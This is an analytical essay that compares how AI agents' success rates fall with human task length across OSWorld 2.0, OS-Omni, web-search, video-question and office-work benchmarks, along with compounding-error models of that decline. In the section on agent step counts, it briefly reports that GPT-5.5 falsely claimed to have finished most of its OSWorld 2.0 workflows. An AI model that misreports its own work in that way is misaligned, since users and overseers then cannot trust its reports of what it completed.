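The results in *OSWORLD 2.0* are consistent with a gradual decline, although the paper describes completion as collapsing on the longest workflows. GPT-5.5's fitted curve predicts a success rate of about 5% in the longest band, and at that rate it would fail all 17 workflows in that band more than 40% of the time. The drop from 17% to 5% just before that band is the difference between four successes and one.

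The human times are also rough estimates. Two annotators each chose a range for every workflow, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. The typical lengths of the shortest and longest bands are only about three doublings apart, so random errors in the estimates could flatten the curve considerably. The true slope may therefore be steeper than 0.6.

The step limit affects some models' success rates. On the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the workflows with a limit of 150 steps, 13% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% under all three limits. As in the security contests, a tight limit would probably make Claude's success fall more steeply with task length, but it would barely change the results for GPT-5.5.

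### Joining the old and new benchmarks

The two versions of OSWorld could serve as two points on one curve of success against task length, as METR suggested for MATH and AIME. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the original tasks and 20.6% on the new ones. Its log-odds of success fell by 2.97 while the median task length doubled 5.6 times, a slope of 0.53 per doubling.

The new workflows are not only longer but also use more applications or services, an average of 2.4, up from 1.35. Some information arrives midway, and some is available only if the agent asks a simulated user. The designers also rejected workflows that were long only because they were repetitive. A two-minute task with these complications could be much harder than a two-minute task in the original OSWorld, so part of the fall in success may not be due to length.

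The result also depends on which model's scores are compared. Dong reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on the original OSWorld, about the same as Opus 4.8. On OSWorld 2.0, Snorkel AI lists Opus 5 twice at the same effort setting, with 31.4% and 44.3% full completion. Those scores would give a slope of 0.43 or 0.33 between the two benchmarks. The slope is shallower than for Opus 4.8 because Opus 5 improved only on the long workflows.

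Some of the failures that remain on short tasks may come from errors in the benchmark. Qian found that 15.3% of the failure verdicts in the audit were wrong, either because the scoring program rejected a valid result or because the task was broken. Like the faulty questions on GPQA Diamond, such errors can flatten a strong model's curve.

### How all-or-nothing scoring steepens the fall

If an agent has a 95% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, its chance of passing all *n* is 0.95 to the power *n*.

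| Checkpoints | Average partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 30 | 95% | 21% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |

If human time grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, the full-completion rate falls with a slope of about 1.1 between 10 and 30 checkpoints, while partial credit doesn't fall. The agent is equally good at every part of every task, so the entire slope comes from the rule that one mistake fails the task.

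This effect depends on longer tasks having more checkpoints. If every task had 27 checkpoints, the rule would still reduce success at all lengths, but it would steepen the curve less. For example, an agent that passes 97% of checkpoints on short tasks and 95% on long ones would fully complete 44% of the short tasks and 25% of the long ones. From short to long tasks, the log-odds of success would fall by 0.53 for a single checkpoint and by 0.85 for the whole task.

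Checkpoint results in real workflows are far from independent. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would pass all of them about once in 11 million attempts, but it completed about one workflow in five. Passes must cluster, with some runs passing every checkpoint and others failing many, perhaps because of one early misunderstanding. The table therefore overstates how much all-or-nothing scoring lowers the score of a real agent with a given average checkpoint pass rate.

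The slope depends heavily on whether the score gives partial credit. On the longest workflows, partial-credit scores stayed high while full completion fell to zero. Using Claude Opus 4.8's partial-credit score instead of its full completion rate would cut the slope between the two OSWorld benchmarks from 0.53 to 0.26.

A partial-credit score of 50% doesn't mean an agent has a 50% chance of finishing the task, so it can't supply a 50% horizon in METR's sense. In a talk written up in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the researcher Mengqi Yuan explains that checkpoints carry different weights and that the program grades each one separately on the final state. An agent can therefore get an early part wrong and still earn credit for later parts.

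All-or-nothing scoring magnifies grading errors too. If each checkpoint has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work, a perfect run fails about 10% of the time with 10 checkpoints and about 24% of the time with 27. In one workflow, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate was for too small an amount, asked the user for a corrected one and submitted the application. It still lost credit, which the researchers traced to the way the scoring program compared answers.

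### The newest scores

In early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's leaderboard with 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial credit, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39.3% and 69.6%. Only about 30% of the 108 workflows take an hour or less, so Claude Opus 5 must have completed at least a fifth of the longer ones.

That calculation assumes the score covers all 108 workflows, which is doubtful. Completing 47 would give 43.52% and completing 48 would give 44.44%, so 44.33% must either be an average over several runs or leave some workflows out.

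Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, warns that the June and August releases differ in tasks and grading, and that some companies report results only for tasks that work offline. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% full completion and 77.9% partial credit. Snorkel AI's write-up of the talk gives figures above 45% and 60% for the same model.

Partial scores have since risen further. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.1, a newer version of the benchmark, compared with 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These partial scores aren't broken down by task length, so they can't be used to update the slopes, but they do make the June results a poor guide to what current agents can do.

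### Steps and minutes

Another 2026 benchmark shows why the unit of length matters. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. People needed an average of 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task, compared with 15 steps and 112 seconds on the original OSWorld, so the tasks were 4.5 times as long in steps but only about 1.8 times as long in time.

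The new tasks thus take 4.5 times as many steps but only 1.8 times as many minutes, which is 2.2 doublings in steps and 0.8 in time. The same fall in success between the two benchmarks would therefore look about 2.6 times as steep per doubling of human time as per doubling of human steps. OS-Omni's tasks need many actions, but a person finishes one in under three and a half minutes.

Success on OS-Omni also varies widely by operating system. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded on 68.5% of tasks overall, compared with 77.3% for people. Three leading models did better than people on Linux, but the best results on iOS and macOS were only 41.7% and 54.2%, more than 25 points below the human rates. A mix of systems that changes with task length can distort the slope, just as a change of subject does.

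### Web browsing

WebArena's human times are better than OSWorld 2.0's in one respect, because METR took them from recordings of people doing the tasks rather than from an annotator's guess. Calculating how steeply agents' success falls with task length also requires the agents' results on each task, which METR left for future work.

Newer scores on web tasks have the same limitation. Anthropic reports an overall score of 82.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on WANDR, a test of searching for information, under a relaxed scoring rule.

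*Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Pneg and Wang, September 2026) breaks down success on a search benchmark by length, but it measures length by the number of actions the agent took. The study includes BrowseComp-Plus, whose 830 questions require an agent to find information in a fixed collection of documents, a narrower skill than operating websites. The agent could take up to 100 actions per question.

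DeepSeek-v4-flash, run in a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting, succeeded in 97.2% of the runs that ended within 20 actions (279 of 287) but only 14.1% of those that took 61 to 100 actions (24 of 170). If typical runs in the two groups took 12 and 80 actions, the log-odds of success would fall by about 2.0 with each doubling of the action count, more than three times METR's slope per doubling of human time.

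### Why an agent's own step count misleads

An agent usually stops searching when it finds an answer, but when it can't find one it may continue until it reaches the limit. Long runs are therefore often the result of failure, so that slope of 2.0 doesn't mean that success falls unusually fast on longer searches.

Suppose every question on a benchmark would take a person ten minutes. An agent answers 70% of them correctly within 20 actions each, and fails the rest after using all 100 actions it is allowed. Its success rate falls from 100% to zero as its action count rises, but a plot of success against human time would have only one point, at 70%, and so no slope to measure.

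The bias can also go the other way. An agent that gives up quickly produces short failures, which would make success seem to fall less with length, or even rise. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 stopped too early or wrongly reported that it had finished in 90 of 108 runs, and was substantially limited by steps or time in only one.

Step counts also depend on the agent, not just the task. On the same 108 workflows, GPT-5.5 used an average of 150 tool calls, while Claude Opus 4.7 used 318 when it made one call at a time and 597 when it could make several at once. Measured in tool calls, the benchmark is therefore about two doublings longer for Claude Opus 4.7 in the second setup than for GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues similarly caution that run length reflects both the task's difficulty and the agent's behaviour, so their results don't show what would happen if the action limit changed.

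Human time and the number of steps in a reference solution are both fixed before the agent starts. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs, the same study uses a measure that is also fixed in advance, the number of separate places in the code that the reference fix changes. DeepSeek-v4-flash solved 65.3% of the bugs whose fix changes one place and 37.8% of those whose fix changes three, a slope of about 0.7 per doubling. Grouping the runs by the agent's own action count instead gives a slope of about 0.9.

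The gap between the two kinds of slope could be larger or smaller for web search. Measuring it would require timing people on the BrowseComp-Plus questions, or running experiments that lengthen the same search while keeping everything else fixed.

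## Video questions and text-based office work

In video benchmarks, a model watches a clip and answers a question about it, usually a multiple-choice one. The clip may last ten seconds or an hour. A longer clip gives the model more to search through, while the question stays much the same. On most of these benchmarks, success hardly falls as the videos get longer. It also hardly falls with task length in the largest study of text-based office work, in which experienced workers rated the answers.

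### From short clips to hour-long videos

Video-MME has 900 questions for each of three video lengths: under 2 minutes, 4 to 15 minutes, and 30 to 60 minutes, according to *Beyond Frame Selection* (2026). METR reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of the questions on the shortest videos and 67.4% of those on the longest. If typical videos in those two groups last 1 minute and 45 minutes, the model's log-odds of success fall by 0.77 over 5.5 doublings of video length, a slope of 0.14 per doubling. METR extrapolates that its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

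That figure includes lucky guesses. With four options per question, those scores imply that the model knew about 76% of the answers on short videos and 57% on long ones. Removing the guesses raises the slope only to 0.16, but the model would then know half of the answers at a video length of about 144 minutes, compared with 1,000 minutes for a 50% score with guesses included. METR was right not to give a horizon for Video-MME.

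Success also depends little on video length in two other benchmarks. LongVideoBench has videos from 8 seconds to an hour, and GPT-4o scored only 10 points lower on the longest group than on the shortest. A fall from 70% to 60% over about seven doublings would be a slope of 0.06. Success doesn't fall steadily with length either, since models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds. On LVBench, METR found that video length barely affected success.

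Long videos might seem easy only because most of their footage is irrelevant to the question, so METR measured how success changes with the amount of relevant footage. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on the 3,000 questions in CG-Bench, which marks the segments that contain the evidence for each answer. The success rate fell by an estimated 0.87 percentage points with each doubling of relevant footage, with a 95% interval from a 2.1-point drop to a 0.3-point rise. The model got about half of the questions right, and near 50% a one-point change is about 0.04 in log-odds. The slope is therefore about 0.03 per doubling, and only 0.08 at the steep end of the interval. METR ran only this model, and stronger ones might behave differently.

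### Questions that require watching everything

METR warns that people can skip through videos. It also suggests that the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the video's length. A question may refer to three moments, whether the video lasts five minutes or an hour.

Skipping can't explain the whole difference. If human times vary only 5- to 10-fold, Gemini 1.5 Pro's slope per doubling of human time is between 0.23 and 0.33, only about half of METR's 0.6.

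If METR is right about the number of steps, success should fall faster when a question forces the model to search the whole video. The steepest fall does come from such a benchmark. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions that each depend on a brief event, such as a ball changing direction. In a timed sample, 88% of these events lasted a second or less. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, answered over 41% of the questions on videos shorter than 20 seconds but only 4.76% of those on videos longer than 3 minutes. If typical lengths in these two groups are 10 seconds and 4 minutes, the slope is about 0.6, the same as METR's.

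The longest group is small, however. Its score of 4.76% matches one correct answer out of 21, and three correct answers would have halved the slope. The scoring is also unusually strict. A multiple-choice answer counts only if the model picks the right option in every ordering of the options, which removes most of the lucky guesses that raise scores on other benchmarks. A person looking for a one-second event can't safely skip ahead, so the length of the video is closer here to the time a person would need.

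Counting has a similar effect. In *FCMBench-Video* (2026), which tests models on videos of documents, counting the documents became much harder as videos lengthened from 20 to 60 seconds, while recognising their types stayed about as easy. Longer videos showed more documents, and missing one makes the count wrong. In *Cambrian-S* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5 for recalling things from hour-long videos and only 10.9 for counting objects in them. Its counts levelled off at a small number however many objects appeared. But *Spatial-TTT* (2026) describes a model that keeps updating itself as it watches, and its performance on the same two tests stays stable as videos get longer. How steeply success falls with video length therefore depends on how the model processes the video as well as on the task.

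### Gentle falls and their causes

*Never Look Back* (2026) measures the effect of video length on UCS-Bench, which has recordings of up to 20 minutes. When a model saw 48 frames of each recording, its log-odds of answering correctly fell by 0.16 with each doubling of length. In a 20-minute recording, those frames are 25 seconds apart, so the model can easily miss what it needs. A control that saw no video showed no such fall, so the questions about long recordings weren't simply harder to guess.

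On another benchmark in the same study, the control without video lost 0.155 per doubling, so the questions themselves must have differed between short and long recordings. *OmniCompass* (2026) has the same problem, because its long videos had different content from its short ones. All ten models it compared were worse at finding the right moment in the long videos, but the pattern was less consistent for its other tasks.

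Subtitles can offset most of the fall in scores on longer videos. In *DataVista* (2026), which tests models on videos that present data, GPT-5 scored about 68% on videos of up to 9 minutes and 59.4% on longer ones. Adding subtitles raised its score on the longer videos to 66.9%, probably because the model no longer had to find the same information in the frames. Subtitles raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the longer videos by only 0.3 points.

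Some models do no worse on long videos. The baseline model in *HIMMEL* (2026) scored slightly higher on Video-MME's longest videos than on its shortest. In *VLX-VR* (2026), a model trained to seek out evidence in a video did best on videos of 15 to 30 minutes, at 83.4%, and fell to 74.75% on longer ones. It did worse on videos under 15 minutes than on those over 15 minutes, so the slope of about 0.5 between the two longer groups does not hold across all lengths.

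| Benchmark and model | Shorter videos | Longer videos | Slope per doubling of video length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.7% | 67.4% | 0.14 |
| Video-MME, baseline in *HIMMEL* | 60.7% | 62.0% | −0.01 |
| *DataVista*, GPT-5 without subtitles | 68.3% | 59.4% | 0.15 |
| *DataVista*, GPT-5 with subtitles | 68.3% | 66.9% | 0.02 |
| UCS-Bench, model with 48 frames | — | — | 0.16 |
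| Moment-Video, Seed-2.0-Pro | 41% | 4.8% | 0.6 |

The DataVista slopes assume typical lengths of 2 and 12 minutes. Apart from Moment-Video, every slope in the table is below 0.2.

How finely a system records a video can matter as much as the video's length. *VMSA* (2026) describes an agent that answers from stored notes on each segment of a long video. With notes on 16-second segments, it scored 72.8% on LVBench and 74.1% on the long videos of LongVideoBench. With 60-second segments, its scores were 4.6 and 5.7 points lower, probably because a single note then covered several events.

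Video-MME is also becoming too easy to show much about how success falls with task length. *WeMM-Video* (2026) reports an overall score of 86.4% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. At that level, faulty questions can flatten the curve, as they do on GPQA Diamond.

### Sixty thousand ratings of office work

Mertens and colleagues measured task length in hours of work, which avoids the problem with video length. They started from O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select the tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and GPT-5 to turn those tasks into specific scenarios. The current results cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios.

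In one scenario, the model has to split a restaurant bill three ways, with the right discounts and taxes, because the till has failed. This takes a person about five minutes. In another, which takes about a week, the model has to design a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturing firm.

Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote the answers. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers, without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% ran from half an hour to 25 hours.

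The ratings run from 1 to 9. An answer succeeds if it gets at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits as minimally sufficient. Of the 60,845 rated answers, 60% succeeded.

For each tenfold increase in task length, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so the slope is 0.08 per doubling. The fitted success rate falls from 65% on half-hour tasks to 54% on 25-hour tasks. At METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, it would fall from 65% to 6%.

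The curve is about as flat under stricter standards, so the lenient standard doesn't explain its flatness. In the study's first release, based on about 17,000 ratings, the slope was 0.09 for answers rated 7 or more, 0.09 for those rated 8 or more and 0.07 for those rated 9. The standard affects the horizon far more. Leading models of mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours if a rating of 7 was enough, but nine minutes if they needed an 8.

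Some of the fall in success on longer tasks comes from differences between occupations. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope dropped to 0.05, so longer tasks must be more common in occupations where the models do worse at every length.

### Do job families differ?

The first release gave these results for some of the 22 job families, converted here to slopes per doubling:

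| Job family | Ratings | Success rate | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 485 | 69% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Architecture and engineering | 580 | 53% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Arts, design and media | 1,035 | 55% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Management | 1,920 | 53% | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Computing and mathematics | 1,955 | 56% | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Office and administrative support | 1,865 | 63% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
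| Law | 250 | 47% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Protective service | 210 | 61% | −0.05 | 0.07 |

These figures don't establish Mertens and colleagues' conclusion that slopes differ sharply between families, because the small families have large errors. Cochran's Q, a standard test of whether all 22 families could share one slope, gives 22.5, and chance alone would give 21 on average. The spread in the first release is therefore about what one would see if every family had the same slope.

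The outlier has since disappeared as more ratings were added. In the larger dataset, no family has a slope above 0.12, and roughly half show no statistically significant fall. Those families may still have slopes close to the average, since a test on a few hundred ratings can easily miss a slope of 0.08.

The computing and mathematics row is the most useful for comparison with METR because this family includes software developers. Its slope is only 0.08, so the subject alone can't explain why success falls so much faster on METR's suite.

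### Larger models and newer models

Success falls slightly more steeply with task length for larger models than for smaller ones, but equally steeply for newer and older models. The table gives the fitted success rates for each group, with size measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Models | 10-minute tasks | 40-hour tasks | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 billion parameters | 63% | 50% | 0.07 |
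| Over 100 billion parameters | 73% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Released before 2025 | 63% | 47% | 0.08 |
| Released in 2025 | 71% | 56% | 0.08 |

The larger models lead by 10 points on short tasks but by only about 5 on long ones. The newer models lead by 8 or 9 points at both lengths. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine short steps, which size alone doesn't provide. The difference in slope remains when they account for release date, so the other possibility they mention, that the larger and smaller models came out at different times, seems unlikely to explain it.

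### What METR's slope of 1.08 means

Mertens and colleagues compare their slope of −0.27 with the −1.08 they got by refitting METR's original data. They don't give a unit next to −1.08, but in a later simulation they use it in their own equation, which measures task length in factors of ten. On that scale, −1.08 is a slope of 0.33 per doubling, about half of METR's 0.6.

This is probably because they fitted one curve to all the models together, as they did with their own data, while METR fits a curve to each model and averages the slopes. The models in METR's original data range from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. GPT-2 nearly always fails and o3 nearly always succeeds on one-minute tasks and on many that are somewhat shorter or longer. The two models' average success rate therefore stays near 50% across that range, even though each model's own curve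 is steep.

The pooled fit by Kwa and colleagues supports this reading because success falls by about 7 percentage points per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.3 near 50% success.

Pooling the 41 models hardly flattens the office-work curve, because their success rates differ much less than those of GPT-2 and o3. When Mertens and colleagues allowed each model its own level of success, the slope stayed at about 0.08. The fair comparison is therefore between 0.08 and METR's 0.6, a sevenfold difference rather than the fourfold one that the paper's own figures suggest.

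Very short tasks don't explain the difference either. METR's suite has many tasks that take only seconds, and the office study has none. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the pooled slope fell only from 0.33 to 0.30.

### Errors in the reported times

Random errors in task length make the fitted slope flatter, and the office study relies on workers' estimates. To test how much this matters, Mertens and colleagues assumed a true slope of −1.08, added random errors to the 60,845 reported times and fitted the curve again. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the typical error was a factor of 5.5. They call an error that large implausible and conclude that bad estimates don't explain their result.

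The simulation sets the bar too high, because it treats the reported times as correct and then adds errors to them. Those times already contain whatever errors the workers made, so the true times must be less spread out than the reported ones. The reported times have a standard deviation of about 2.2 doublings. If some of that spread is error, a much smaller mistake is enough to flatten the curve:

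| Typical error in a reported time | Share of the variance that is real | True slope that would look like 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.08 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 84% | 0.10 |
| Factor of 2 | 55% | 0.15 |
| Factor of 2.4 | 28% | 0.29 |

These are approximations, but the same method reproduces the factor of 5.5 fairly well when the errors are added to the reported spread. METR's researchers, who guess task lengths as part of their job, are typically wrong by a factor of about 2. If the workers were equally accurate, the true slope would be about 0.15. If they were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5, most of the gap to METR's pooled slope would disappear.

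The accuracy of the workers' time estimates is hard to check because each scenario seems to have had only one worker. Most workers also gave their estimate after reading the five answers. If better answers made a task look quicker, this would have steepened the curve. My best estimate of the true slope is between 0.1 and 0.2, which is still far below 0.6.

### One-page answers, rated by people

A model in the office study works very differently from an agent on METR's suite. It gets a prompt of about 150 words and writes a single answer of at most 700 words, with no tools and no earlier steps whose mistakes could affect the result. The plan for the nine-month training programme has the same word limit as the restaurant bill. A person might spend the week talking to managers and working out a budget, but the model only has to write a page or two that another worker finds acceptable. As with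 the video questions, the model's work grows much less than the length of the task.

Automatic tests also treat mistakes differently from human raters. A worker noticed when one model charged guests the wrong amount for half a plate of calamari, but an outline for a training programme contains few errors that are so easy to check. If short tasks are easier to check than long ones, models will fail more short tasks than they otherwise would, which flattens the curve of success against task length.

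Inconsistent ratings would also flatten the slope. If the true success rate were 95% on short tasks and 20% on long ones, but raters gave the wrong verdict a fifth of the time, the measured rates would be 77% and 32%, and the slope would shrink by more than half. There is some evidence that careless rating is not the main cause, since workers who passed every attention check produced the same slope as those who failed one. But even attentive workers can disagree about what a manager would accept.

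The choice of tasks probably matters as well. GPT-5 rejected scenarios that required anything other than text or lacked necessary information. Many long jobs are hard because someone has to find that information first, so the filter removes a larger share of the difficulty from long tasks than from short ones.

Data on real use suggest a slope between the two. Anthropic (2026) had Claude review one million conversations from its chat app and one million requests from its programming interface, which mostly serves businesses. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the task had succeeded. On business requests, the success rate was roughly 60% for tasks under an hour and 45% for tasks over five hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Taking half an hour and eight hours as the typical lengths in these two groups gives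 a slope of about 0.15.

These results have their own biases, since users mostly bring tasks they expect Claude to manage. Users can also split a long job into parts and correct Claude along the way, particularly in the chat app. Success in the app fell to 50% at a task length of about 19 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for business requests and about 2 hours for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on METR's suite.

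## Why slopes differ between kinds of task

The measured slopes run from about 0.1 for office work and most video questions, through 0.6 on METR's suite, to about 1.3 on Project Euler. Success falls because longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, and those chances grow faster with length in some kinds of work than in others. But a fitted slope is also flatter when tasks of equal length vary more in difficulty or when researchers timed them less accurately, so two domains can have different slopes even if agents lose reliability at the same rate in each.

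### Steps that all have to succeed

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result:

probability of success = *p*ⁿ

If every step must succeed and each has the same independent chance of failing, doubling the number of steps squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25% after one doubling and about 6% after two. The log-odds of success then fall by an average of 0.85 per doubling between 80% and 50% success, and never by less than 0.69 per doubling.

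Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to get the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate *s*:

number of steps = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% it has the same chance of completing 138 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. The horizon grows roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) also points out. Higher reliability per step therefore moves the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, which fits METR's finding that weak and strong agents have similar slopes on its suite.

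The slope changes with how quickly the number of steps grows with human time. If a task that takes people twice as long has twice as many steps, the slope is about 0.85 per doubling of human time. If it has only 1.4 times as many, the slope is about 0.42. The table shows how fast the number of steps would have to grow to produce the measured slopes if nothing else affected them.

| Kind of work | Slope | Growth in steps per doubling of task length |
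|---|---|---|
| Project Euler, median model | 1.3 | 2.9 times |
| METR suite | 0.6 | 1.6 times |
| Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro (by video length) | 0.14 | 1.1 times |
| Office work | 0.08 | 1.07 times |

The two lowest figures are plausible, because the models' own work hardly grew with the length of the video or the office job. The Project Euler figure is harder to believe, because GPT-5.4's slope of 0.8 would require 1.9 times as many steps per doubling of human time, but Holmes and Schmitt found that it used only 1.6 times as many tokens. Longer problems probably have harder steps as well as more of them.

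### When errors can be repaired

In most real tasks, an agent can make some mistakes and still succeed. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. An agent that reruns its tests can often find a mistake and undo it.

The effect on the slope depends on when the agent repairs its mistakes. In the table below, an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps. In the middle column, it immediately catches nine out of ten mistakes. In the last column, it catches none immediately, but at every later step it has a 4% chance of fixing the work.

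| Steps | No repair | Nine in ten caught at once | 4% chance of repair at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 92% |
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 87% |
| 40 | 67% | 96% | 83% |
| 80 | 45% | 92% | 80% |
| 160 | 20% | 85% | 80% |

If an agent catches its mistakes immediately, its horizon becomes ten times longer but the slope stays the same, because only the rate of fatal errors changes. If it can repair mistakes later, the curve flattens, because a longer task also gives it more time to recover. Success then levels off at 80%, where the agent repairs mistakes as fast as it makes them. Slopes should therefore be shallower in domains where agents can check and redo their work than in domains where mistakes can't be undone or noticed.

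### From steps to a logistic curve

Mertens and colleagues derive the logistic curve itself from dependent steps. They assume that a task has a number of critical steps, *N*, which all have to be free of fatal errors, and that this number grows as a power of human time, *T*:

*N* = *N*₀ × *T*^γ

A model can complete some number of critical steps before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if that number is at least *N*. The number varies from one attempt to the next. If its logarithm follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, then:

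log-odds of success = constant − (γ ÷ σ) × log₁₀ *T*

The slope per doubling of task length is 0.301 × γ ÷ σ. It is steep if the number of critical steps grows quickly with the time a human needs for the task (a large γ), or if the model breaks down after a predictable number of steps (a small σ). Better models raise the constant, which shifts the curve without changing its slope.

If critical steps grow in proportion to human time, so that γ is 1, METR's slope of 0.6 requires a σ of 0.5. The middle half of attempts would then break down between 0.3 and 3.6 times the typical number of steps. Luck alone, with the same chance of failure at every step, would give a range of 0.4 to 2, so METR's slope leaves some room for differences between tasks. Under the same assumption, the office slope of 0.08 would require a σ of 3.7, and the middle half of attempts would break down between one ten-thousandth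 of the typical number of steps and ten thousand times it. That range is implausibly wide, so if this model is right, critical steps must grow much more slowly than human time in office work.

Mertens and colleagues attribute the differences in slope between job families to γ, the degree to which longer tasks chain more steps together. But they didn't count steps, and σ could differ between families too. It is also unclear whether the families' true slopes differ. In the full set of ratings, Cochran's Q for the family slopes is about 29, and a value that high would come up by chance about one time in nine if all the families had the same slope.

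### Making the same task longer

Most of the slopes so far come from comparing different tasks, and long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Some researchers have instead lengthened a task while changing as little else as possible.

Sinha and colleagues used about the simplest task that can be lengthened. They gave a model a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Without written reasoning, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

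Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. Even when the history contained no mistakes, the models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long history by itself lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose, and larger models were no less affected. Mistakes in the history had little effect on models that reason in writing before they answer.

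That second effect can't steepen the success curve in this experiment, because a run already counts as failed after its first mistake. It matters for tasks where errors can be repaired, because a model that keeps making mistakes after the first one is less likely to recover, so repair flattens the curve less.

### Four kinds of chain

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) compared several task structures in 10,664 runs by nine models, mostly from 2024. In the ledger task, the model updates several account balances and then reports one of them. In the reference chain, it follows one variable through a series of assignments, with distractions in between. In the cipher task, it applies a series of edits to a short string of text.

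Success fell most steeply on the cipher task for every model. It fell less steeply on the ledger and, for the strongest models, least steeply on the reference chain. Mittal attributes the cipher result to each wrong edit spoiling every later one. But a wrong balance in the ledger may be in an account that the final answer doesn't depend on. These differences are good evidence that a task's structure affects the slope, since the models and the numbers of steps were the same.

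The fourth task required the agent to use a tool. It had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, so it couldn't plan the route in advance. These are the results for four of the stronger models:

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
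| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |

A constant failure rate per link can't explain all of these falls. At a constant rate, Qwen2.5-72B's 87% success at 8 links would fall to about 75% at 16, but it scored 13%. The percentages are consistent with 15 runs per cell, which is too few to measure slopes precisely but enough to rule out luck as the explanation for a gap that large. The failure rate per link must therefore rise as the chain grows. One possible cause is badly formatted output or tool calls, which affected 21% of runs across the study and became more common with length.

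Mittal also tested whether the agents struggled with the number of steps or with the amount of text they had to read. When the model received one instruction per turn and kept its full history, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with each doubling of steps. They fell by a similar 0.40 when it received all the instructions in one message, and by 0.69 when its history was shortened. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline. The single-message result is stronger evidence for this than the shortened-history result, because shortening the history also removed some of the model's earlier work, which it may have needed.

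### Longer web, computer and robot tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks in four domains for a benchmark called HORIZON. The robot tasks used a simulator with two arms and three coloured cubes. The model wrote a complete plan from four basic actions, such as moving an arm or closing a gripper, and the simulator then carried it out. Over four increasing levels of length, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and then 7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and then 4%.

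If the four levels contain one to four subtasks, GPT-5-mini's log-odds of success fell by about 2.5 per doubling of subtasks. Compounding alone would have left its success rate at about 74% on the longest tasks, since 0.93 to the fourth power is about 0.74. Combining the subtasks must therefore have made each one harder. For instance, stacking two cubes can knock a third out of place, and a model that writes its whole plan in advance can't adjust. The percentages match nine tasks attempted three times each, so the exact slope is uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the expected 74% and the observed 7%.

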